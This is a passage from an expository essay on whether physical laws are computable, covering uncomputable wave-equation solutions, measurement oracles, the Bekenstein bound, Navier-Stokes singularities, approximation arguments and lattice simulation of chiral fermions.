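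Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, argues that Gisin and Del Santo attack a strawman. A pencil has a length, but the number for that length depends on the unit, so the digits aren't physically in the pencil. On this view, determinism requires only that the world have a definite state, which real numbers can represent. Kwok is right that a number isn't part of an object, but the choice of units doesn't remove the problem, because the ratio of two pencils' lengths is the same in every unit. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) gives ratios of distances as an example of the quantities in question. If such a ratio has an exact value, that value is either computable or uncomputable. Kwok leaves open whether a definite state would contain infinite information.

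Gisin and Del Santo have not explained when a digit becomes definite, which they call the classical measurement problem. This might happen spontaneously, or only when a measuring instrument or other large system requires a value. A universal rate would not work, because one chaotic system may use up one digit per step and another a thousand. Making the rate depend on the system seems to require new equations, which would make the proposal a different theory rather than a new interpretation of classical physics.

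In 2026, Gisin still considered this problem unsolved, but he offered a "very vague" sketch in which nature can create only a limited number of new bits per second in each cubic meter. Describing 20 highly entangled particles, each with two possible measurement results, takes about 2²⁰ numbers, or roughly a million. If new information weren't created fast enough, the particles might split into two groups of ten, which together need only about 2,000 numbers. That could limit quantum computers.

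Palmer (2025) makes a more definite prediction in a rival proposal, *Rational Quantum Mechanics*. He notes that the numbers in a quantum state could be uncomputable and replaces them with fractions that have a large fixed denominator L. A system of N qubits then contains N × L bits. Standard quantum theory describes it with 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 continuous parameters, so for large enough N there is less than one bit for each parameter. Palmer estimates L from the effects of gravity and concludes that the advantage of quantum algorithms such as Shor's factoring method will stop growing by 1,000 qubits. A quantum computer would then never factor the 2,048-bit numbers used in encryption. If one did, Palmer's theory would be wrong, but quantum states could still be discrete on a finer scale.

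### What the Bekenstein bound limits

Gisin supports his claim about finite information with a result from the physics of black holes. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy S of at most

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the limit to bits. For an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of 10 centimeters, E is mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

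*TASI lectures on the Holographic Principle* explains that the entropy in such bounds is the logarithm of the number of orthogonal quantum states, which a measurement can distinguish with certainty. A qubit has only two of these, so it can store one bit, but its amplitudes vary continuously and could be uncomputable. The entropy bound therefore limits how much information one can store in a region and retrieve from it, but does not limit how many digits an exact description of the region's state would need. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) goes too far when it describes the bound as the most information anyone would need to describe the system perfectly.

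The bound also gives no reason to remove real numbers from classical physics, because it depends on ħ and would vanish if ħ were zero, as in a purely classical world. Gisin grants that a real marble requires a quantum description and offers a simpler argument, that every stored bit takes up some space. This argument is also about storage, and a marble whose position has infinitely many digits would be an infinite memory only if someone could set and read all of them.

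The bound does support the weaker assumption in Arrighi and Dowek's quantum theorem, that measurements on a finite region have only finitely many possible results, though even here it has conditions. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, defends it against several proposed counterexamples, but only for complete systems with weak gravity. Bousso, in *Bound states and the Bekenstein bound*, finds that it probably holds if the interactions that confine a system are included. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), the widely accepted proven version concerns how well a state can be distinguished from empty space, which doesn't fully capture Bekenstein's idea.

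### Measurement as an oracle for a computer

If nature contains uncomputable quantities, a computer might use them by measuring them. Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker study this possibility by connecting a Turing machine to an idealized experiment. The experiment serves as an oracle, an outside device that the machine can query.

*Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms* (Beggs, Costa and Tucker, 2009) gives an example in which a machine measures the unknown mass μ, between 0 and 1 kilogram, of a particle at rest. The machine chooses a test mass m and fires it at the particle at about 1 meter per second. The test mass bounces back if it is lighter than the particle and continues forward if it is heavier. The machine starts with a test mass of half a kilogram, and each collision halves the range in which μ must lie, which gives one more binary digit of μ.

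The measurement is slow when the masses are nearly equal, because the test particle barely moves after the collision. By conservation of energy and momentum, it takes (m + μ)/|m − μ| seconds to travel the one meter to a detector. If μ is about 0.3 kilograms and the test mass differs from it by 2⁻¹⁰ kilograms, this takes about 10 minutes. At 2⁻²⁰ it takes a week, and at 2⁻³⁰ about 20 years. The time grows exponentially with the number of digits. Beggs and colleagues found the same exponential growth for standard measurements of distance, electrical resistance, temperature and other quantities, and conjecture that it holds for every realistic experiment.

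Suppose, nevertheless, that the digits of μ encode χ. Beggs and colleagues encode each digit of the message as three digits of μ, which prevents long runs of 0s or 1s that would bring μ too close to a test mass. With no time limit and test masses that are exact or as precise as necessary, the machine can answer any halting question by reading far enough into μ, which is hypercomputation.

Computer scientists are usually more interested in polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Because the time needed to read μ grows exponentially with the number of digits, the machine can then read only about log n digits for an input of n symbols, up to a constant factor. That is still enough to solve some uncomputable problems. For example, let a string of 2ᵏ ones stand for the question of whether the kth pair of program and input halts. The machine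 needs to read about 3k digits of μ, which takes time proportional to 2³ᵏ, the cube of the input's length.

The result still holds when the test masses have a fixed error. If the errors are random and evenly spread, the machine can fire the same nominal mass many times and estimate μ from how often it bounces back, much as repeated tosses reveal the bias of a coin. The machine can then solve every problem in the class BPP//log⋆ in polynomial time. These are the problems that a computer with random bits can solve in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, if it also receives about log n bits of advice for an input of length n. The advice depends only on n and may be uncomputable. In *An Analogue-Digital Church-Turing Thesis*, Beggs, Costa and colleagues propose this class as the upper limit on what all such machines can solve in polynomial time. If they are right, some problems that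 an ordinary computer could eventually solve would still take the machine more than polynomial time, whatever the value of μ.

All of the extra computing power comes from the number encoded in the mass. A randomly chosen mass would have an uncomputable value with probability 1, but by Sacks's theorem the probability that it would help solve the halting problem is zero. Someone would therefore have to make a mass that encodes χ. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) cites an analysis by Ed Blakey in which the infinite precision needed to manufacture certain devices outweighs even the exponential resources needed for measurement. Atoms also limit how precisely a mass can encode a number. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so binary digits beyond about the 85th would correspond to less than one atom. Measuring to the 85th digit would take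 more than 10¹⁷ years.

Using a computer to run the experiment also limits which masses the experiment can measure. The computer must decide how long to wait for each collision, and it can only follow a computable schedule. For some masses μ, no computable schedule is long enough. Beggs and colleagues construct uncountably many such masses, with binary digits that alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s whose lengths eventually exceed every computable function. These runs bring μ so close to some test masses that, under any computable schedule, the computer eventually fails to wait long enough and learns only finitely many digits of μ.

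These unmeasurable masses are rare, since a mass picked at random is measurable to any number of digits with probability 1. A mass can be uncomputable and still measurable. A mass of exactly 1/8 kilogram is computable, but this method can't measure it, because the test mass of 1/8 kilogram stops at the collision and never reaches a detector. No program running the experiment can decide in finite time whether a mass is measurable, because any finite run leaves an interval that contains both measurable and unmeasurable masses.

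## Equations of physics with computable data and uncomputable solutions

The uncomputable results discussed so far come from chance, from uncomputable numbers in the starting data, or from invented laws with the answers to halting questions built in. Around 1980, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a differential equation can turn computable data into an uncomputable solution, even when chance plays no part and we know every starting value exactly.

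### An equation with many solutions, none of them computable

The equation y′ = F(x, y) assigns a slope to each point (x, y), and a solution is a curve that has the assigned slope at every point it passes through. If F is continuous, Peano's theorem guarantees at least one solution near any starting point. In 1979, Pour-El and Richards constructed a computable F on a square for which no solution is computable on any interval. Aberth (1971), in *The failure in computable analysis of a classical existence theorem*, had proved a similar result for a single starting point.

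A simplified version of the construction shows how a program can exist for F but not for y. Let the slope be 2√y where y is positive and −2√|y| where y is negative, and start at y = 0. The curve can follow x², follow −x², or stay at 0 for any length of time before leaving in either direction. If a small constant ε is added to the slope, the curve reaches at least 1 by x = 1 when ε is positive, however small it is, and falls to −1 or lower when ε is negative.

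Each program now gets its own stretch of the x-axis. The stretches shrink so that they all fit into the square, and F returns the curve to 0 between them. On a program's stretch, ε is 2⁻ᵏ if the program halts after k steps and prints 0, −2⁻ᵏ if it halts after k steps and prints 1, and zero otherwise. F is computable, because running a program for 20 steps determines ε to within a millionth. But a program that could calculate the curve's height on every stretch could also perform the sorting task described earlier, separating programs that print 0 from those that print 1, which is impossible even with random bits.

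The 1979 equation must have more than one solution, because Keijo Ruohonen proved that if there is only one, it is computable. A program can keep ruling out curves with the wrong slopes until those left lie in a narrow band around the solution. Since the 1979 equation doesn't determine what happens next, it isn't a good model of a deterministic law.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

The 1981 result is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a standard equation of physics with a unique solution. The wave equation, u_tt = u_xx + u_yy + u_zz, describes waves such as sound in still air. Here u is the height of the wave at each point (for sound, the pressure above or below normal), and the units make the wave's speed 1. Suppose the wave has the shape f at time 0 and is momentarily at rest. Pour-El and Richards proved that f can be a computable real function while the solution at time 1 is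 continuous but not computable. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) notes that the height at one particular point can then be an uncomputable number.

To see how, take a starting wave that depends only on the distance r from a center. Kirchhoff's formula, the general solution in three dimensions, then gives the height at the center at time t as

f(t) + t·f′(t).

The first term arises because the part of the wave that started at distance t reaches the center at time t. The second arises because the wave converges on the center from all sides, which magnifies small differences between neighboring shells. If f(1) = 0, the height at the center at time 1 is f′(1), the slope of the starting wave at distance 1, so focusing the wave differentiates it.

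It remains to find a computable f with an uncomputable slope at r = 1:

1. Number all pairs of program and input, run them side by side, and list those that halt in the order in which they do so. Let a(i) be the number of the ith pair on this list.
2. For each i, add the ripple 2^(−a(i)−i) · sin(2ⁱ(r − 1)) to f. (A smooth cutoff removes the ripples near the center.)
3. The ith ripple is lower than 2⁻ⁱ, so the first 20 ripples give f to within a millionth. A program can calculate f to any accuracy in this way.
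4. The slope of the ith ripple at r = 1 is 2^(−a(i)). The sum of these slopes has a 1 as its nth binary digit exactly when the nth pair halts, so it is the uncomputable number χ.

Suppose the fifth pair halts so late that it is the millionth on the list. Its ripple is 2^(−1,000,005) high, so a program can leave it out of any ordinary calculation of f, but it adds 1/32 to the height at the center at time 1.

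In this example, the center is the only place where the height at time 1 is an uncomputable number. At a distance s from the center, with s between 0 and 1, the height is

[(1 + s)·f(1 + s) − (1 − s)·f(1 − s)] / 2s.

This formula contains no derivative, so the height is computable for every computable s above 0. In 1997, Pour-El and Ning Zhong constructed a computable starting wave whose solution isn't computable in the neighborhood of any point of a chosen region of space and time.

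Waves don't focus in one dimension. If the wave starts at rest, its height at x at time t is the average of f(x + t) and f(x − t), so the solution is computable whenever f is.

### The theorem on bounded and unbounded operators

Pour-El and Richards (1983), in *Computability and noncomputability in classical analysis*, examined which standard operations on functions can turn computable functions into uncomputable ones. Their general answer depends on whether an operator, meaning a rule that turns one function into another, is bounded or unbounded. If we measure the size of a function by its greatest absolute value, an operator is bounded when there is a fixed number C such that the output is never more than C times as large as the input. Integration from 0 to x, for x between 0 and 1, is bounded with C = 1. Differentiation is unbounded, because sin(1000x)/1000 stays within 1/1000 of zero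 but has a slope of 1 at x = 0, and replacing 1000 with larger numbers makes the function as small as we like while the slope there remains 1.

Pour-El and Richards (2017, first published in 1989) summarize their First Main Theorem as "bounded operators preserve computability, and unbounded operators do not." *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* lists the theorem's conditions. The operator must be linear, meaning it turns a sum of inputs into the sum of their outputs. It must also be closed, meaning that if a sequence of inputs and the corresponding outputs both converge, the limit of the outputs is the output for the limit of the inputs. There must be a list of basic functions, such as polynomials with fractions as coefficients, whose combinations can approximate all the others, and a program must be able to compute the operator's output for each function on the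 list.

For an operator with bound C, a program can compute the output within an error e by approximating the input within e/C with basic functions and combining their outputs. For an unbounded operator, we can find inputs as small as we like whose outputs have size 1. Adding such inputs with the weights 2^(−a(i)), as in the wave example, gives a computable input with an uncomputable output.

The theorem needs the condition on basic functions because a bounded operator can still be uncomputable. The quantum operator described earlier, which flips a bit exactly when a given program halts, is bounded but violates this condition. The theorem shows that an unbounded operator can produce an uncomputable result even if a program can compute its effect on every basic function.

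*The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory* notes that the theorem applies to differentiation, Fourier series and many other operations, because nearly all the well-known operators of analysis are linear. The heat equation preserves computability because heat flow never raises the maximum temperature or lowers the minimum.

### What a program has to know about the starting wave

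One objection to the wave example is that the starting wave isn't smooth enough. The wave equation contains second derivatives, but f has only a first derivative, because the slopes of its finest ripples change too abruptly. The solution therefore satisfies the equation only in a generalized sense. If f had a continuous second derivative, some number M would limit the size of f″ near r = 1, and the quotient (f(1 + h) − f(1))/h would differ from f′(1) by at most Mh/2. A program that contains M could then calculate f′(1) to any accuracy by choosing a small enough h.

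Klaus Weihrauch and Zhong gave a more general reply by asking what information a program should receive about the starting wave. They proved that one program can calculate the later wave from every possible starting wave if it receives approximations in a suitable norm, a measure of the size of a function and so of the difference between two functions. These norms belong to Sobolev spaces, which describe functions by local averages instead of values at points and take account of slopes as well as heights. Sun, Zhong and Ziegler (2019), in *Computability of the Solutions to Navier-Stokes Equations via Recursive Approximation*, regard this result as having resolved the controversy.

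A wave's energy depends on its slope and its rate of change. In the example above, the ripple for a pair that halts very late is extremely low but extremely steep, so its energy is about the same as if the pair had halted early. A program that ignores the ripple makes a tiny error in height but a large one in energy. The wave equation conserves energy, so the step from the starting wave to the later one is bounded with C = 1 in a norm based on energy.

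| What the program receives about the starting wave | What it has to calculate | Can one program do this for every start? |
|---|---|---|
| Heights | Heights | No |
| Heights and slopes | Heights | Yes |
| Approximations in energy | Approximations in energy | Yes |
| Heights | Averages over a region of fixed size | Yes |

nLab, in its entry on the Church-Turing thesis, explains the difference by distinguishing two types of computability, one for whole numbers and one for infinite sequences. It describes the wave process as uncomputable in the first sense and computable in the second. This is misleading, because the step from heights to heights is uncomputable in the second sense too. Weihrauch and Zhong obtained a different answer by changing the information that the program receives.

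The form of the data also affects how long a calculation takes. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) considers a one-dimensional wave on a circle. For some smooth starting velocities that a program can calculate quickly, no program can quickly calculate the wave's later height at a certain point, unless some counting problems are much easier than computer scientists expect. If a program is instead given the strength of each frequency in the starting wave, it can quickly calculate the strength of each frequency in the later wave.

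Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers three ways to use the 1981 wave as a computer. An experimenter could prepare the starting wave exactly, but that would require getting infinitely many properties right. She could prepare waves whose heights come closer and closer to the right ones, but their heights at time 1 need not approach those of the true solution. Or she could match both the heights and the slopes ever more closely. The results would then approach the uncomputable solution, but she would need the slopes of the starting wave, which no program can compute. Weihrauch concludes that a wave computer that beats a Turing machine is very unlikely. The example therefore does not refute the modest form of the physical Church-Turing thesis.

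A defender of the bold claim can object that the choice of norm is a physical assumption. The wave equation does not require that two waves differ by little energy to count as close, and someone who wants a computable universe has an obvious reason to choose that norm. The objection is correct, but comparing waves only by their heights is also an assumption. Under that assumption, two starting waves can be indistinguishable to any given instrument and still have very different heights at the center at time 1.

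The last row of the table gives a way to avoid the dispute. A microphone has a finite size and responds to the average pressure over a region. The average of the later wave over a small ball around the center depends only on the heights of the starting wave, as averaging the formula for points at distance s shows. A program can therefore predict the microphone's reading to any accuracy, even for the starting wave in the example. The same is true of Pour-El and Zhong's wave, because averaging the solution with a given weighting gives the same result as averaging the starting wave with a different, computable weighting.

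The uncomputability thus lies in the exact values at points, and it refutes the bold thesis only if physical fields have such values and obey the wave equation at every scale. Sound in air does not meet these conditions, since with distances in meters the 36th ripple would have a wavelength of less than 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the size of an atom.

### States, averages and energy levels in quantum mechanics

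The choice of norm is less controversial in quantum mechanics. The usual norm is the square root of the total probability. If two states are close in this norm, every measurement has nearly the same outcome probabilities in both. Unitary operators leave this norm unchanged, so they are bounded. Weihrauch reports a proof by Zhong that a program can compute the later state of a single particle from its initial state, the external force and the elapsed time.

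A quantum state can be computable even when its average energy is not. The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold studied computability in quantum mechanics in the 1990s. One difficulty in this area is that energy and many other quantities correspond to unbounded operators. An oscillator, for example, has energy levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, measured from the lowest. If level 2ⁱ has probability 2^(−a(i)−i) for every i, and level 0 has the remaining probability, a program can compute the state, because all the levels after i = 20 together have a probability below one in a million. But each term adds 2^(−a(i)) to the average energy, which is therefore χ. An experimenter could not determine χ by measuring many such oscillators, because many of its digits depend on levels so improbable that they would almost certainly never appear.

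The individual energy levels are eigenvalues, the possible results of measuring the energy. Pour-El and Richards proved in their Second Main Theorem that, for operators that meet similar conditions, each eigenvalue is a computable number, but there may be no single program that lists them all. Ruth Dillhage showed that one can still use a program for such an operator to produce a list of numbers that comes arbitrarily close to every possible measurement result.

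### Fluids and the Navier-Stokes problem

The First Main Theorem covers only linear operators, but the equations of fluid flow are nonlinear. The Navier-Stokes equations describe a fluid with viscosity, and the Euler equations describe one without it. Pour-El and Richards listed the computability of Navier-Stokes flows as an open problem in 1989.

Sun and colleagues solved part of this problem for a fluid in a two-dimensional square. They proved that a program can take approximations to the initial velocity and the external force, find a positive time T, and calculate the velocity and pressure up to T within any requested error. The program starts with a simpler, linear version of the flow and corrects it repeatedly, with a known bound on the error after each correction. T depends on the starting data and may not be the longest time possible.

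In two dimensions, a flow that starts smooth remains smooth. According to *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025), Jean Leray proved this for the whole plane and Olga Ladyzhenskaya for bounded regions. Whether it also holds in three dimensions was a Millennium Prize Problem until 2026, when mathematicians working with AI systems showed that it does not. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, proves that a flow driven by a smooth external force can develop a singularity in finite time. On November 20, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof for a fluid with no external force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that they also formalized it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Finite-Time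 Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a fluid without viscosity.

A proof that every flow stays smooth would have implied that a flow with smooth, computable data is computable at any fixed time. If such a flow has a unique smooth solution up to time t, the velocity and its rates of change stay below some limit until then. A program can try finer and finer approximations and check how nearly each one satisfies the equations. If the mismatch is small enough compared with the rate at which errors can grow, the true flow must be close to the approximation. Smoothness guarantees that some approximation will eventually pass this check. The argument doesn't guarantee a fast program or a forecast from imperfect data. Nor does it answer questions about the unlimited future, which are at issue with flows that imitate Turing machines,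 such as those in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025).

A solution that becomes singular can still be computable before the singularity. For example, the function 1/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, but a program can calculate it for every computable t below 1. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, describe a flow that starts from rest and becomes singular at time 1. Its maximum speed grows at least in proportion to (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. A millionth of a time unit before the singularity, this factor is just over 1,000.

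Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof relies on computation. According to Tao, they calculated an approximate singular flow numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that earlier proofs for forced fluids build a singular flow by adding ever finer ripples. This resembles the wave example, except that the sizes of these ripples don't depend on which programs halt.

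Singularities do raise two new questions about computability. One is whether a program can predict when a flow will become singular. The method of checking approximations can confirm that a flow is still smooth at a given time, but if the flow has become singular by then, the search may never end. For some computable ordinary differential equations, no program can decide in every case whether the solution lasts until a given time. The 2026 proofs don't settle whether the same is true of fluids.

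The other question is what to compute after the singularity, when the flow is no longer smooth. Mathematicians can use weak solutions, which satisfy the equations only on average, but Sun and colleagues note that their uniqueness has been proved in two dimensions but not in three. If several weak solutions continue the same flow, the equations no longer determine what happens next, as in the 1979 example.

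A real fluid would stop following the equations before reaching either difficulty. In Lei and Ren's flow, the width of the central region shrinks roughly as √(1 − t). If the region is one centimeter wide with one unit of time left, it is about as narrow as a water molecule with 10⁻¹⁵ units left. The Navier-Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, so they don't apply at that scale.

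## What an approximate computer model of the known laws establishes

Engineers rely on computer solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, although the equations treat a fluid as continuous when it actually consists of molecules, and the computer solves them only approximately. People who think nature is computable often point to such successes and say that a computer model need only approximate a physical process. Their opponents answer that an approximation isn't the process itself. The disagreement is hard to settle because "approximate" can describe both how a program differs from an equation and how the equation differs from nature.

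### Effective approximation

An effective approximation comes from a single program that takes any margin of error, however small, and always returns a value within that margin of the correct one.

Approximations that converge to a value make it computable only if a program can also bound their error. The binary digits of the number χ record which pairs of program and input halt. A program can run the first n pairs for n steps each and write a 1 for every pair that has halted so far. The resulting fractions approach χ as n grows, but no program can compute how close they are, because the third pair, for example, may halt only after a trillion steps.

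A model that has only matched the data so far establishes even less. Suppose a formula fitted to ten years of tide records has never been wrong by more than 3 centimeters. It could still be wrong by more tomorrow, and it gives no way to reduce the error to a millimeter.

Approximation does not help predict results that can only be 0 or 1. A program that always answers 1/2 is within 1/2 of every toss of a quantum coin, but one that always comes within 0.4 has in effect predicted every toss, because rounding its answers gives the results. Anyone who answers the argument from quantum randomness by saying that a model need only approximate must therefore mean approximating the probabilities, which sampling reproduces, and not the individual results. The reply makes sense as it stands for continuous quantities such as temperature and position.

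### Euler's method with a guaranteed error

Leonhard Euler's method solves a differential equation by following the current slope for a short step, recalculating the slope and repeating. For example, let y be the temperature difference between a cup of hot coffee and the room, scaled to start at 1. With a suitable unit of time, the coffee cools according to y′ = −y. Euler's method with step h replaces y with (1 − h)y at each step. Ten steps of length 0.1 give 0.349 at time 1, whereas the exact value is 1/e, or about 0.368.

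We can limit the error without knowing the exact value:

1. Over one step, a straight line departs from the true curve by at most h²/2 times the largest size of y″. Here y″ = y, which never exceeds 1, so each step adds an error of at most h²/2.
2. Each step also multiplies the error from earlier steps by 1 − h, so old errors shrink.
3. Reaching time 1 takes 1/h steps, so the total error is at most (1/h) × (h²/2) = h/2.

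A step of 1/500 is small enough to keep the error to at most 1/1000. The 500 steps give 0.3675, which is wrong by about 0.0004. Keeping the error to at most a millionth takes 500,000 steps. The program can work with exact fractions, so rounding adds no error.

In other equations, old errors may grow. Suppose that changing y changes the slope by at most L times as much, and that y″ never exceeds M in size. The error after time T is then at most

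(Mh/2L)(e^(LT) − 1).

Because of the exponential, long calculations require a lot of computation, but a small enough h still achieves any requested accuracy. The program must be given L and M, and no such M exists for the wave with an uncomputable height.

### Two inferences that need another premise

A process isn't necessarily computable just because a model of it is. A computable length can agree with every ruler measurement of a pencil even if the pencil's true length is uncomputable. Similarly, the probabilities of a quantum coin are computable, but an infinite sequence of its outcomes is, with probability 1, uncomputable.

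The argument becomes valid if we add two assumptions: that the model's equations describe the process exactly at every scale, and that a program can approximate their solutions to any chosen precision. Every later value is then computable if the starting data are. Mathematicians can prove the second assumption, but experiments can only support the first, never establish it, because every test has limited precision.

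Ziegler offers a more cautious version, supporting the physical Church-Turing thesis with the many physical systems that people have simulated and the constant failure to solve the halting problem by physical means. This is reasonable inductive evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because people mostly simulate systems whose equations they already know how to handle.

Opponents are wrong to infer that a process is uncomputable because every model of it is inexact. By that reasoning √2 would be uncomputable too, since every printout of its digits stops somewhere. The error may also come from one particular program, as when double precision sends a computable orbit of the doubling map to 0. To repair the argument, opponents would have to show that every possible program fails to meet some requested error bound for some input. Pour-El and Richards proved a result this strong for the wave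 equation, when the program receives only the heights of the starting wave. Listing the faults of existing weather models is not enough, because the proof must also cover programs that nobody has written.

### Simulating a system and the system's computing

Even a perfect simulation of a system wouldn't show that the system itself is computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many different cellular automata can model the same galaxy, with different time steps and different numbers of states per cell. If being modeled this way made the galaxy a computer, it would be performing all these computations at once, which isn't what people mean when they say that a computer performs a computation.

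Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, discuss a simple account of physical computation that requires a system's states to match those of a computation, even in situations that never arise. This implies that every deterministic system computes some function, a result Jack Copeland tries to avoid by adding conditions on what counts as computing.

The same gap appears in arguments about the mind, because a program that reproduced what a brain does would not show how the brain does it. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) finds that the best-known attempts to show from the Church-Turing thesis that inner computations explain mental capacities are all unsound.

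In *Pancomputationalism*, Müller (2014) separates the claim that the world is a computer from the claim that we can describe it as one. He rejects both as theories, the first because it makes physical facts depend on computational ones, which he considers absurd, and the second because the facts don't determine which computational description is right. Stannett (2009), in *The computational status of physics*, is more sympathetic. He reformulates quantum theory so that physical behavior can count as "computing something", in the sense that a machine computes by passing from state to state. His version limits the forms that hypercomputation could take but doesn't exclude it. The bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis doesn't depend on which of them is right, because it requires only that a program can reproduce a physical process.

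### Feynman's demand for exact simulation

In a 1981 lecture, published as *Simulating Physics with Computers* (Feynman, 1982), the physicist Richard Feynman set a stricter standard than numerical approximation. He wanted to discuss a computer that does exactly what nature does, which would have to account for everything that happens in a finite region of space and time with a finite number of logical operations. Existing physics allows arbitrarily short distances and sums with infinitely many terms, so Feynman concluded that, if exact simulation is possible, "physical law is wrong."

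He suggested that space might be a lattice of points and that time might advance in jumps. Light would then travel at slightly different speeds in different directions, and experimenters could look for the difference. Experiments of the time already required the jumps to be shorter than about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) cites a later limit based on the most energetic cosmic rays. If spacetime were a cubic lattice, its points could be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ meters apart. The Planck length is a hundred million times shorter than that, so this evidence doesn't rule out a lattice at the Planck scale.

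A computer can approximate a physical process that fails Feynman's test of exact simulation. Even steady motion in a straight line fails the test, because no computer can store most starting positions exactly, but a one-line program approximates the motion within any requested error. Deutsch's principle also requires perfect simulation, but by a quantum computer, whose states vary continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little positive evidence that the universe is a cellular automaton. It suggests that a wish for exact models motivates the idea, and it questions why nature should permit them.

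### Quantum systems with finitely many states

The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ amplitudes. If each qubit interacts only with its neighbors, a program can divide time into steps of length h and apply the interactions one after another within each step, although in nature they act together. Each step adds an error of at most C·h², and the program can compute C from the strengths of the interactions. Later steps don't magnify the error, because unitary operators preserve the size of the difference between two states. The total error after a time T is therefore at most C·T·h, which has the same form as the bound for the coffee. As long as the strengths are computable numbers, one program can calculate the probabilities of all measurement results within any requested error.

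The memory needed to store the amplitudes doubles with each additional qubit. Fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which take up 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. With 300 qubits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the visible universe. Programs can avoid storing them all in many cases, but no known method avoids exponential growth in time or memory in every case.

A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, so these figures don't affect whether the system is computable. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson applies this reasoning to a picture in which the observable universe amounts to about 10¹²² qubits. A quantum computer, or even a classical one, could then simulate it to high precision, though a classical computer that stored every amplitude would need a list of 2 to the power 10¹²² entries.

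### Fields on a lattice

A field has a value at every point of space, so a program can't list all its values. Lattice gauge theory replaces continuous spacetime with a finite grid. Physicists then calculate quantities such as the mass of the proton by averaging over all possible field configurations on the grid, weighted as the theory specifies. For the strong force, which holds protons together, a grid with 64 points in each direction of space and 128 in time has about a billion variables. No computer could work through all the configurations, so physicists use Monte Carlo methods, which pick configurations at random with probabilities proportional to their weights.

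Physicists repeat the calculation on finer grids and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. This works very well for the strong force, but the guarantee is stronger for a fixed grid than for the extrapolation. On a fixed grid, the average is an integral over finitely many variables with limited ranges, which a program can in principle calculate within any requested error. Agreement between ever finer grids is good evidence that the results approach a limit, but an effective approximation also requires a proven bound on the remaining distance to that limit, and the approximations to χ lack such a bound.

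### The obstacle of chiral fermions

The weak force, which causes some radioactive decays, is harder to put on a grid because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed fermions. Fermions are the particles of matter, such as electrons and quarks, and a massless one is left-handed if its spin points opposite to its motion. Theories that make this distinction are called chiral. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, is chiral.

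In 1981, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that, under reasonable assumptions, every left-handed massless fermion on a lattice has a right-handed partner with the same charge. *Symmetric mass generation and the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem* (Golterman and Shamir, 2026) lists the assumptions: the fermions don't interact, the rules are local and the same at every lattice point, massless particles obey relativity in the continuum limit, and the charge is exactly conserved and comes in discrete amounts.

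A graph shows the reason in one dimension, where moving right or left takes the place of handedness. On a lattice with spacing 1, the momenta p and p + 2π describe the same wave, so the graph of energy against momentum must repeat every 2π. A simple formula for the energy is E = sin p, and the slope of its graph is the particle's velocity. The graph crosses zero upward at p = 0, which gives a particle moving right. To repeat, it must also cross zero downward, and it does so at p = π, which gives an unwanted particle moving left. Other smooth formulas have the same problem, because a repeating curve must cross zero downward as often as upward.

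The theorem restricts only one method of simulation, so it doesn't show that chiral theories are uncomputable. Aaronson points out in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* that even if lattice methods couldn't simulate the Standard Model, that would be little evidence that no other method could.

Physicists have tried several ways around the theorem. In symmetric mass generation, a strong additional interaction is supposed to make the unwanted partners too heavy to matter. Golterman and Shamir show that the theorem still applies to such models under certain conditions, one of which is that the remaining massless particles don't interact in the continuum limit. They think the approach could still work, but they want each proposal to show which condition it avoids. *Exactly Solvable 1+1d Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories* (2026) constructs chiral theories with one dimension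 of space, but its method still needs to be extended to three dimensions and to the more complicated symmetries of the Standard Model. *Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories from Symmetry Disentanglers* (2026) sketches a model of the part of the Standard Model that involves a charge called hypercharge. The model requires an extra neutrino that carries no Standard Model charge.

*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) constructed a lattice version of the whole Standard Model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the work on the proof, and the Lean proof checker verified its mathematical statements. Craig started from overlap fermions, an established method that avoids unwanted partners by modifying the definition of handedness on the lattice. That method does not determine a phase, a complex number of size 1, in the rule for adding up fermion configurations. The phase has to be consistent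 across all configurations of the force fields, and Craig determined it by comparing fermions on finer and finer lattices.

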